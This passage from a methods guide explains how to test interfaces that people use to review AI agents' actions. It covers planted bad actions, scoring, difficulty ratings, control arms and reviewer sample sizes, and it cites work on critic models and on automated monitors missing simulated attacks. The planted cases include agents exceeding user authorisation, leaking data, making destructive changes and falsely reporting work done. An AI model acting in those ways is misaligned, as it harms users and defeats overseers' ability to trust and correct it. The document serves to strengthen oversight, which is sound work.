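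The set should also include omissions, such as a backup the agent never made. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information from a paper. Human reviewers may differ, but they too would have to notice something that is not on the screen.

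### Making each case harmless

The simplest way to plant a bad action is to alter only the displayed text, as Anthropic did in its experiment with approval prompts. This works when the reviewer can see only the prompt. With a receipt or a review pane, it can penalise careful reviewers, because someone who opens the file behind an altered summary would find nothing wrong, accept the work and be marked as having missed a bad action.

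For those displays, testers can let the bad action happen in an isolated copy of the system, with invented data and dummy accounts, and record the session. The trace, files and version history will then be consistent. Someone who did not build the case should confirm that a mistaken approval cannot affect a real system. The team should also limit who can read the finished set, because it shows what reviewers overlook.

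Testers must also decide where in the oversight process to introduce each case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws across all their agents' activity and measure the share that neither AI monitors nor people identify. It reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so a company with excellent reviewers could still miss most bad actions. The proposed measure suits a whole oversight system. To test an interface, testers need to put the cases directly in front of reviewers. Otherwise, they won't know whether the reviewer or the monitor missed a case.

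### Fixing what counts as a catch

Before the test, the team should write down what is wrong with each planted action and what a reviewer has to do to get credit for catching it. OpenAI used descriptions like these in an early evaluation of "critic" models, which are language models trained to find errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug as if they had found it during a review. Contractors then judged whether critiques written by people and by models had identified the bug, and they agreed with one another more often when they had the written description.

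The models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But critiques with more claims were more likely both to include the inserted bug and to list problems that did not exist. A scoring rule that gives credit for every complaint, real or not, would therefore favour reviewers who complain a lot.

A stricter rule gives credit only if the reviewer flags the right action and says what is wrong with it. In the human study in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), reviewers looked for errors in an agent-generated research paper and recorded a summary, location and explanation for each one. An approval prompt normally requires only a click, but testers can ask the reviewer for a reason immediately afterwards.

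Some answers will be hard to score. A reviewer might stop an email to the wrong recipient only because it is badly written, and the team should decide in advance whether that counts as a catch. A reviewer might also report a fault that nobody planted. Experts who do not know which interface the reviewer used should check these reports, and a confirmed fault should not count as a false alarm.

The same experts can check the labels by sorting all the actions into bad and acceptable without seeing the testers' answers. The team should then remove any action on which they disagree. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) used a weaker check, in which an expert approved all 12 planted defects and all 12 clean versions. The expert had co-written the paper and already knew the proposed labels.

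### Rating difficulty

Testers should rate how hard each case is to detect before they use it. Among the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%. Participants resolved 15 of 24 (63%) for the two defects with the highest rates and 4 of 24 (17%) for the two with the lowest. A team that tested its old interface on the hard pair and its new one on the easy pair would see an apparent improvement of 46 percentage points even if the new interface were no better.

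Organisations that send staff simulated phishing emails have the same problem. Slides on the subject from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list ten click rates, from 3.2% to 49.3%. NIST researchers developed the Phish Scale to help organisations interpret such figures, and the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to use it.

The scale has two parts. The first is a count of cues, meaning features that might reveal the email as a fake, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised link or a generic greeting. The guide lists 23 kinds, and every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. The second part, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. The rater gives each of five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

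A = E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ − E₅

E₁ is how closely the email imitates a workplace process, E₂ its relevance to the recipients' jobs, E₃ its fit with current events, and E₄ the worry it creates about not clicking. E₅ is how much training or warning the recipients have had, which the formula subtracts because it makes detection easier. The two parts together give the difficulty:

| Number of cues | Strong alignment (18 or more) | Medium alignment (11–17) | Weak alignment (10 or less) |
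|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose an email about an overdue invoice has six cues. For a finance department, it might score 8, 8, 2 and 6 on the first four elements. Subtracting a training score of 4 makes A 20, so the email is very difficult to detect. For laboratory technicians who never handle invoices, the first two scores might be 2 and 0. A would then be 6, and the same email would be only moderately difficult. Because difficulty depends on the reviewers as well as the item, a set rated for software developers needs to be rated again before accountants use it.

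Nobody has established an equivalent scale for agents' actions, but testers can use its two criteria by counting the signs in the underlying record that something is wrong, such as a recipient outside the company or a missing test result, and judging how naturally the action fits the task. An action with several warning signs and no obvious purpose would be easy to catch, and one that fits the task and has only a single sign would be hard. Two people should rate each case separately and discuss any differences.

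Raters should judge how hard each case is from the full record and ignore both interfaces. If they count the signs shown on the new interface, they will label some cases easy because that interface makes the signs more visible. A comparison of "hard" cases would then leave out some of the new interface's successes.

A team should avoid choosing cases just because its current interface fails on them. Some of those misses will have been bad luck, so the catch rate will tend to rise on a second attempt even if the new interface is no better. McAleese and colleagues did something similar when they asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, which was useful for training better critics, but selecting cases this way would be unfair to the old interface in a comparison.

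### Cases in which the summary is wrong

Some planted cases must come with a wrong summary from the interface. If every summary correctly reports the fault, reviewers can catch every fault by agreeing with the summary. The test would then measure the summary's accuracy, and reviewers who checked nothing would score as well as those who checked every action.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in research on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

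Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But the pattern was absent from questions about long stories that participants had no time to read and would have known little about beforehand.

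This strategy can look like oversight. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. A model gets 75% right, including 75% of the questions the person can't answer. If the person accepts the model's answers to those questions, the combined score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%. The pair scores higher than either the person or the model alone, even though the person caught none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

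Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to investigate. The group with suggestions got 73% right and the group without them got 74%, so neither did better than someone who accepted every answer from the model.

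Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, although less so than in the right ones. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The questions were outside most participants' expertise. Experts judged that only 39% of the model's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would have led a non-expert toward the right answer. Reviewers who know the subject may do better, but the experiment gives reason not to assume that time spent checking leads to more catches.

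Testers should therefore calculate the score of an imaginary reviewer who always follows the interface, and compare real reviewers with it. They should also report the catch rate separately for actions with accurate and wrong summaries. To predict the overall catch rate in use, they can combine the two:

H = (1 − e) × H_accurate + e × H_wrong

Here e is the share of bad actions that the interface summarises wrongly in ordinary work. If reviewers catch 80% of bad actions with accurate summaries and 20% with wrong ones, the overall catch rate is 74% when e is 10% and 44% when e is 60%. Testers can estimate e by running the real summarising software on their planted cases. They should use the software's own mistakes wherever possible, because a wrong summary written by a tester may sound different from the others.

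Some acceptable actions should also have a wrong summary that warns of a problem that does not exist. Otherwise, reviewers could learn that any disagreement between the summary and the record means the action was planted.

### Adding acceptable actions

Testers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate unless the set includes acceptable actions. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) makes the same point about phishing tests, which must include genuine emails to measure how often staff report them. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that caught 71 errors may also have flagged a lot of sound work.

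*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) used both planted defects and correct changes to test how well automated checks and an AI code reviewer protect a set of research tools. Of 65 planted defects, 47 passed the automated checks, and the AI reviewer caught 46 of those. But it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, a false-alarm rate of 58%. These results give the reviewer a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.8. It could tell defects from correct work to a useful degree, but anyone who relied on it would have to deal with false alarms on more than half of the correct changes.

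The acceptable actions should resemble the bad ones. If every deletion in the set is harmful, reviewers can do well by stopping all deletions. A harmful deletion could be paired with the same kind of deletion in a job where the user asked for it, and a report sent to the wrong person with the same report sent to someone entitled to read it. Such pairs test whether reviewers understand the task, as they must in real work. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* tested AI auditors on pairs of this kind, and they identified 10 of 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions. Because there were only 12 clean versions, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 24%.

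Most of the set should be routine steps, as in ordinary work. These keep reviewers from expecting a difficult judgement every time, and show whether the interface makes reviewers suspicious of harmless actions in general.

### Holding cases back and running a pilot

A team that improves its interface after each test will gradually fit the design to the cases it has used. At the start, it should therefore write enough cases for several rounds of testing and divide them at random into sets, within each category and difficulty level. Designers should not see the later sets.

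Anthropic used this approach for the automated check behind auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared one set of simulated attacks with Anthropic and withheld another. The strengthened check caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Because Anthropic had never seen these attacks, the gain is better evidence of a general improvement than a higher score on the shared set would have been.

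Variants of the same fault may work for different rounds. Two of the defects in the Python experiment made a program keep the first record it found instead of comparing dates. Participants resolved one in 4 of 12 cases and the other in 5 of 11. These rates are similar, but the numbers are too small to show that such variants are equally difficult.

Before the first round, testers should run a pilot to check whether anything gives the planted actions away. They can show people pairs of actions, one planted and one acceptable, without the agent's task, and ask which is planted. When an action's harm depends on the task, people should pick the planted one only about half the time. If they do much better, something in the wording, length or position is probably revealing it. McAleese and colleagues ran an automated version of this check by training models to recognise altered code. Small models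 struggled and larger ones did better, but the improvement is hard to interpret because a capable model could recognise altered code either by its style or by finding the bug.

The pilot can also test the difficulty ratings. If people miss more "easy" cases than "hard" ones, the ratings need revision. But a small pilot gives only a rough check. Dissanayake and colleagues ran a six-person pilot, and the wide differences between defects did not appear until the main experiment. If each of six people reviews two of six defects, each defect gets only about two attempts.

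### A sample set

The following set contains 24 planted actions and 216 acceptable ones, so 10% of the actions are bad. Each planted action has two close matches and seven routine actions from similar work.

| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard | Planted in total | Of these, with a wrong summary | Close matches | Routine actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 42 |
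| Beyond what the user authorised | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 42 |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Destructive change | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| False report of work done | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 48 | 168 |

The interface's summary hides the problem in 12 of the 24 planted actions. Four of these are at each level of difficulty, so testers can separate the effect of a wrong summary from that of a hard case. In the last category, the agent's own report is false in all four cases, but the summary repeats the false claim in only two. The summary also gives a false warning for 24 of the 48 close matches.

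A reviewer who only followed the summary would catch 12 of the 24 planted actions and wrongly stop 24 of the 216 acceptable ones. That is a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, which gives a d′ of 1.2. From the d′ alone, a team might conclude that the reviewer was reasonably good at recognising bad actions. The team could see that the reviewer had checked nothing by calculating separate catch rates, which would be 100% with accurate summaries and 0% with wrong ones.

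The set is large enough to give a rough overall result for one person. If a reviewer catches 12 of 24 planted actions, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 31% to 69%. The set is much too small to compare that person's results between categories, some of which contain only four actions. Adding reviewers would make the estimate for those four actions more precise, but would not show how people respond to other destructive changes or other leaks. A team that needs a reliable result for one category has to write more cases for it.

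The full set takes two hours at 30 seconds per action, so testers may want to split it into sessions and spread the planted actions across them. The catch rate will probably be lower in real work, where bad actions are usually much rarer than 10%.

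## Comparing the interface with a control

A catch rate is hard to interpret by itself. Reviewers who catch 50% of the planted actions with a new review pane might have caught 35% with the old one, or 60%. To find out, testers need a control, meaning a comparison interface that similar reviewers use on the same actions under the same conditions.

### Reader studies in medical imaging

Developers of medical imaging aids already run experiments of this kind, called reader studies. Radiologists or other specialists (the "readers") interpret the same images with and without the aid, and researchers compare the readers' answers with the known diagnoses. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* contrasts this with asking clinicians whether they "like" an aid's features.

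The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of these aids before they go on sale. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which gives non-binding recommendations for software that marks suspicious areas, describes a design in which several readers each interpret many cases. In the "fully crossed" form, every reader interprets every case both with and without the aid, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. In advance, the developer fixes the measures, the numbers of readers and cases, the analysis and the criteria for success. For each case, readers can first make the practical decision, such as whether to call a patient back, and then rate their suspicion.

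Because disease is usually rare, developers often enrich the set with diseased cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of them malignant. The FDA accepts enrichment but warns that readers may notice that disease is more common than usual and read differently. It also allows sets with unusually difficult cases, although an aid that helps most with those will look more useful than it is in ordinary practice.

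A control lets researchers see whether catches and false alarms change together. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers caught 75% of strokes without AI and 91% with it, while false alarms rose from 11% to 16%. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested an aid for finding a bowel disorder in children. Three radiologists caught about half of the cases with or without it (47.6% and 49.7%), but their false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 7%, which spared healthy children further tests.

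In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some imaging software from its review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petitioners had argued radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA replied that radiologists may not know the true diagnosis before the software has contributed to a wrong one. Reviewers of an agent's work may likewise not know the right answer before the interface has contributed to a wrong decision.

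### Variation between reviewers and between cases

Two sources of chance can mislead testers. The reviewers in the test may benefit more from the new interface than most reviewers would, or the planted actions may be ones that it happens to display well. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe a widely used model, originally from Obuchowski and Rockette, that accounts for both:

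θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

In oversight, θ̂ᵢⱼ is reviewer j's measured catch rate with interface i. Here μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of interface i, Rⱼ is how much better or worse than average reviewer j is in general, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is any extra benefit or harm that reviewer j gets from interface i. The remaining error, εᵢⱼ, includes chance variation in which actions are in the set. Reviewers' errors are correlated because they all judge the same actions, and an action that is hard for one reviewer is often hard for others.

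If the same r reviewers use both interfaces, the variance of the difference between the two average catch rates is:

V = (2 ÷ r) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − C₁ + (r − 1)(C₂ − C₃)]

The σ² terms are the variances of (τR)ᵢⱼ and εᵢⱼ. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are covariances between reviewers' errors. C₁ is for the same reviewer with the two interfaces, C₂ is for two reviewers with the same interface, and C₃ is for two reviewers with different interfaces. General ability, Rⱼ, cancels out because each reviewer is compared with themselves.

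Adding reviewers reduces V, but never below 2(C₂ − C₃). That remainder arises because some actions are easier to catch with one interface than with the other, and only adding more actions can reduce it. More actions do not reduce σ²(τR), the variation in how much reviewers benefit from the interface.

Hillis and Schartz illustrate the tradeoff between the number of readers and the number of patients with data from five radiologists who had read two kinds of heart scan for 114 patients. To detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC (the chance that a reader ranks a diseased case above a healthy one) with 80% power, a new study would need 170 patients with six radiologists or 213 with five. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general.

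Many published studies are close to that minimum. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reports a median of six readers, and 69% of the studies it reviewed had fewer than ten. Radiologists can each read hundreds of images, which partly makes up for their small number. A reviewer who needs several minutes to check an agent's work will judge far fewer cases, so tests of oversight interfaces usually need more people.

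### Choosing the arms

The control should normally be the interface that reviewers use now, because that is the one the team may replace. A plain log is a suitable control only if reviewers have nothing better. Otherwise, a new design could beat the log and still be worse than the current interface.

The second arm is the new interface. A third arm can separate the effect of the interface's appearance from the effect of its content. Reviewers in this arm see the same layout, colours, progress markers and tidy prose as the new interface, but only information that the control also contains. A step summary might read "The agent carried out the actions this step required", and a check mark might appear wherever the log already records that a command finished.

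Two experiments on written explanations used similar controls. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim US Social Security benefits. After each practice problem, one group read an explanation it could apply to other problems, such as that people with long lifespans should claim later because waiting increases the monthly payments. A second group read a "placebic" explanation that only restated known facts, and a third read none.

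In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.5 years for people who had read useful explanations, 3.1 for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. The first two groups' errors differed significantly, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models, in place of human readers, to estimate how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. The models were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with one written for a different forecast. Their average confidence in these three conditions was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests, because the rise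 with mismatched explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and people may not react as the models did.

For an oversight test, restating known facts is better than borrowing a summary from another session. A borrowed summary would make false claims about the agent's work, and reviewers might notice the mismatch or be misled by it. Shymanski and colleagues likewise consider random or misleading explanations unsuitable as a baseline. Neither experiment involved people supervising an agent, so the third arm is still a proposal for oversight interfaces.

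In an invented example, reviewers catch 40% of bad actions with the current interface, 40% with the polished one that adds no information, and 52% with the new one. Their average confidence is 4.2, 5.1 and 5.4 out of 7, respectively. The added information would then account for all of the 12-point gain in catch rate but only 0.3 of the 1.2-point rise in confidence, and the polish would account for the other 0.9.

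An interface's looks and content can be hard to separate. In an experiment described earlier, people answered questions about an agent's records faster after researchers rearranged the same information. A polished interface that adds no information could therefore raise the catch rate by making the log easier to read. That would be a real benefit, and the team might be able to get it without the summaries.

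Adding a third arm increases the total number of reviewers needed by half, and testing more than one difference raises the chance of a false finding. Testers can name the comparison between the new and current interfaces as the main one and treat the rest as exploratory. If two comparisons matter equally, testers can set the false-positive rate for each at 2.5%. In the first sample-size calculation below, that raises the number of reviewers per arm from 97 to 118.

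### Real reviewers or hired testers

The FDA recommends readers who represent the aid's intended users, and cautions that a few readers from one clinic may not be representative. By that standard, the people who normally review the agent's work are the best participants. They know what ordinary work looks like and which actions would cause trouble. But a company may have only 15 of them, and their time is expensive.

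Hired testers make large samples possible, as in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, but they have less at stake than real reviewers. Low motivation can lower the overall catch rate and also hide differences between interfaces. If testers approve almost everything without reading, a good interface will appear to make no difference.

A team can therefore use hired testers to compare early designs and save its real reviewers for the final comparison. For a consumer agent, paid members of the public may be close enough to the real users. In either case, the team should assign participants to arms at random within each level of experience. Advanced programmers did far better than beginners in the Python experiment, so an uneven mix of experience between arms could easily hide an effect of the interface or be mistaken for one.

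Real reviewers also have practice with the current interface, so without training, the test would partly compare a familiar screen with an unfamiliar one. Participants should practise with their assigned version on actions outside the test set, as the FDA recommends for readers.

### Same people or different people

If each person uses every interface, differences in general ability cancel out and the test needs fewer people. But what people remember from one interface can affect how they do on the next. They may remember a specific action. To limit this kind of recall, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same cases. They may also remember that someone planted a harmful deletion, and look for deletions from then on.

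Testers can avoid the first problem by giving each person different actions with each interface. Each set of actions then has to appear equally often with every interface, or an easy set could make one interface look good. The following plan does this for three arms and three sets, A, B and C:

| Group | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current interface, set A | Polished but empty, set B | New interface, set C |
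| 2 | Polished but empty, set C | New interface, set A | Current interface, set B |
| 3 | New interface, set B | Current interface, set C | Polished but empty, set A |

Every interface appears once in each session and once with each set, but the new interface never directly follows the current one. Three more groups with the sessions in reverse order would correct that.

Rotation spreads suspicion evenly across the interfaces but does not remove it. Reviewers should not learn which actions were planted until the test is over. The programmers in the Python experiment nearly doubled their success after seeing how their first programs had done, and an improvement that large could hide the difference between two displays. If suspicion is a serious concern, it is safer to use different people in each arm.

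Imaging researchers sometimes have readers judge each case without the aid and then immediately again with it. This is convenient, but the aided judgement benefits from extra time. Residents who worked in this order in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* raised their average confidence from 3.95 to 4.16 out of 5 on the second reading, but a second look without AI might also have raised it. Readers may also hold back at first because they know help is coming. To counter that, the FDA suggests having readers judge some randomly chosen cases only without the aid, and telling them which ones only after their first answer.

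### What participants are told

Participants who know the test measures how many bad actions they catch will look for bad actions. They will behave more naturally if, like Anthropic's testers, they do not know what the test measures. In imaging, readers should not know how common the disease is in the set, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*.

One compromise is to describe the reviewer's ordinary duty, for example "Decide whether each action should go ahead, as you would at work", without mentioning planted actions or their number. Participants should agree beforehand that some material may be staged, and should be told afterwards what it was. The advance warning makes them somewhat more alert than usual, but equally so in every arm.

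Testers should also not describe any version as new, improved or checked by AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments on whether merely telling people that an adaptive AI is supporting them changes their expectations, ratings and performance. If one group of reviewers hears that its screen has advanced safety features, the test compares descriptions as well as interfaces. Whoever runs the sessions should read from the same script for every arm.

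### Time, session length and prevalence

Reviewers with unlimited time can redo the agent's work, which makes the interface almost irrelevant. Many participants in the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redid the work even with a five-minute timer. Too little time also hides differences between the interface and the control, because reviewers can't check anything. Testers can base a realistic time limit on records of how long workplace reviews take.

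A time limit on the whole session is often more realistic than one on each action, because reviewers then have to decide where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An interface that directs people to the doubtful answers could help a great deal under such a limit, but the benefit might not appear if they had five minutes for each answer.

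Sessions should last long enough for attention to fade, as it seemed to in Anthropic's experiment. Testers can randomly assign each planted action to an early or late position and report the catch rate for each position. Detecting a fall like the one Anthropic found, from 17% to 5%, with 80% power would take about 106 judgements in each position. Showing that a new interface slows the decline would take more judgements, because it means comparing two declines.

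The share of planted actions affects how realistic the test is and how much reviewer time it takes. At 30 seconds per action, 97 reviewers per arm would need about 81 hours in total if each reviewed 100 actions, one of them planted. The 21 reviewers per arm in the calculation below would need 14 hours in total if each reviewed 80 actions, eight of them planted.

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* defends enriched sets on the grounds that they are meant to compare reading with and without the aid, not to measure clinicians' real-world performance. This reasoning holds if enrichment affects both arms equally. It could fail for an interface that mainly helps by keeping people attentive when bad actions are rare, since frequent bad actions would keep the control group attentive too. A team that expects this benefit needs the longer test with rare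 planted actions.

### How many reviewers

Suppose each reviewer judges one planted action. The number needed in each arm is:

n = [z₁ × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates the test should be able to tell apart, and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% two-sided error rate, so if the interfaces have the same catch rate, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, so if the catch rates really are p₁ and p₂, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time.

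For catch rates of 40% and 60%, the numerator of the formula is (1.386 + 0.583)², or 3.88. Dividing by 0.20² gives 97 reviewers per arm. For 13.6%, the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, and 20%, the numerator is (1.036 + 0.443)², or 2.19. Dividing by 0.064² gives 535 per arm. Two arms would therefore need 1,070 reviewers, slightly more than Anthropic's 1,053 testers, even though the improvement would raise the catch rate by nearly half.

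Giving each reviewer several planted actions reduces the number of people, but eight judgements from one person contain less information than one judgement from each of eight people. A careful reviewer tends to catch many of the eight and a careless one few. The within-reviewer correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. If each reviewer judges m planted actions, the variance of the average catch rate is larger than it would be for independent judgements by a factor called the design effect:

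D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The number of reviewers per arm is then n × D ÷ m. With eight planted actions each and a ρ of 0.1, D is 1.7, and telling 40% from 60% takes 97 × 1.7 ÷ 8, or about 21 reviewers per arm. Their 168 judgements are worth about 99 independent ones. The table shows how the requirement changes:

| Planted actions per reviewer | 40% against 60%, ρ = 0.1 | 40% against 60%, ρ = 0.3 | 13.6% against 20%, ρ = 0.1 | 13.6% against 20%, ρ = 0.3 |
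|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | 535 | 535 |
| 4 | 32 | 47 | 174 | 255 |
| 8 | 21 | 38 | 114 | 208 |
| 24 | 14 | 32 | 74 | 177 |

Each extra planted action helps less than the one before. At a ρ of 0.3, tripling the number from 8 to 24 saves only six reviewers per arm in the easier comparison. Testers have to guess ρ at first and can improve the guess with a pilot. They should add one or two reviewers per arm to the smallest figures, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed for small groups.

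If the same people use both interfaces, with eight planted actions in each, the comparison of 40% with 60% could need as few as 11 people in total, compared with 42 in two separate groups. This assumes the interface helps everyone equally. If half the similarity among a reviewer's judgements is specific to one interface, the number rises to 16.

These figures cover variation between reviewers but not between actions. Suppose the new interface raises the catch rate by 20 points on average, but the gain varies across actions with a standard deviation of 15 points. This adds 0.15² ÷ k to the variance of the measured difference, where k is the number of different planted actions in the test. If all 42 reviewers judge the same eight actions, an analysis that accounts for this variation has only about 61% power. Drawing each reviewer's eight actions from a pool of 24 raises power to about 73% without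 adding reviewers.

### Showing that catch rates are equal

A study with 12 people can reveal a problem. If each reviewer sees one planted action and nine of the 12 miss it, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 5% to 57%, so the team can reject a claim that reviewers catch 80% of such actions with this interface. Small studies can also show how misses happen, as participants' comments did in the study of the web agent's review pane.

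But a study of 12 people is too small to show that two catch rates are equal, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their study had limited power. By the calculation given earlier, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Even if all the judgements were independent, 24 per interface would give 80% power only to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 70%. If the new pane really raised the catch rate from 50% to 65%, fewer than one in five studies of this size would detect it.

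To show that two catch rates are practically equal, testers choose an equivalence margin, δ, before the test, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the catch rates, and conclude that the rates are practically equal only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, to rule out a loss larger than δ and a gain larger than δ.

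If both catch rates are really p, the number of independent judgements per arm for 80% power is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

For a catch rate of 40%, this gives:

| Equivalence margin | Planted actions judged per arm, if independent | Reviewers per arm with 8 planted actions each (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,645 | 350 |
| 10 points | 412 | 88 |
| 15 points | 183 | 39 |
| 20 points | 103 | 22 |

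In the review-pane study, the 90% interval would extend roughly 24 points in each direction. A team could therefore claim equivalence only if it considered a drop from 54% to 30% unimportant.

The margin should reflect the harm a missed action could do. If 200 bad actions a year reach a company's reviewers, a 10-point margin allows for up to 20 more misses a year. That might be acceptable for misnamed files but not for leaked customer data. A team that wants to adopt an interface because it saves time only needs to show that the catch rate doesn't drop by more than the margin. With a 10-point margin and the same assumptions, this noninferiority test takes 64 reviewers per arm instead of 88.

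Some results will show neither a difference nor equivalence. Shymanski and colleagues treated differences of less than half a year in average error as negligible, and so found that people who had read empty explanations did as well as those who had read none. But when they compared how helpful people thought the useful and empty explanations were, they found neither a significant difference nor equivalence. A team with such a result should report that its test was too small to show whether the interfaces differ, not that they performed the same.

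Small studies are also more likely to detect a change in confidence than a change in the catch rate. In the review-pane study, confidence ratings with the ordinary trace had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on the seven-point scale. At that standard deviation, detecting a one-point rise in confidence takes about 46 independent ratings per arm, while detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60% takes 97 judgements per arm. An interface that improved both could therefore appear to raise only confidence. Before concluding that an interface raises confidence without raising the catch rate, testers need a confidence interval for the change in catch rate that excludes any gain large enough to matter.

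## Deciding from the results and testing in live use

After comparing a new interface with a control, a team knows how the catch rate and reviewers' confidence changed. What it should do next depends on both:

| Catch rate | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Adopt, but keep any second check |
| Up | Flat | Adopt |
| Flat | Up | Redesign |
| Flat | Flat | Adopt for speed only, if reviews are faster |
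| Down | Up | Withdraw |
| Down | Flat | Redesign, and withdraw any version already in use |
| Too low with every design tested | Up or flat | Move the check to an automated system or a fixed limit |

The table applies only if the false-alarm rate has not risen. If it has, the team should first compare sensitivity (d′) and the consequences of misses and false alarms. "Flat" means the test ruled out any difference that matters, so an inconclusive result doesn't fit any row.

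If the catch rate and confidence both rise, reviewers may have good reason to be more confident, but the team should still check that confidence rose less on misses than on catches.

The review pane that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested comes closest to the third row. Reviewers who used it caught no more wrong answers but were more confident in the ones they accepted. Because the study was small, a team with these results should redesign the pane and run a larger test. The time the pane seemed to save would not justify adopting it while it made reviewers more confident in the wrong answers they missed.

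### When no display is good enough

Sometimes reviewers miss too much even with the best available interface. If they catch half of all attempts to send out customer data, and the company can accept missing only one in twenty, another redesign is unlikely to be enough. Software then has to do the checking, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked dangerous commands far more often than paid testers refused them.

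An automated check also makes mistakes, so the team should test it with planted actions too. In tests by Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of simulated attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, and still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

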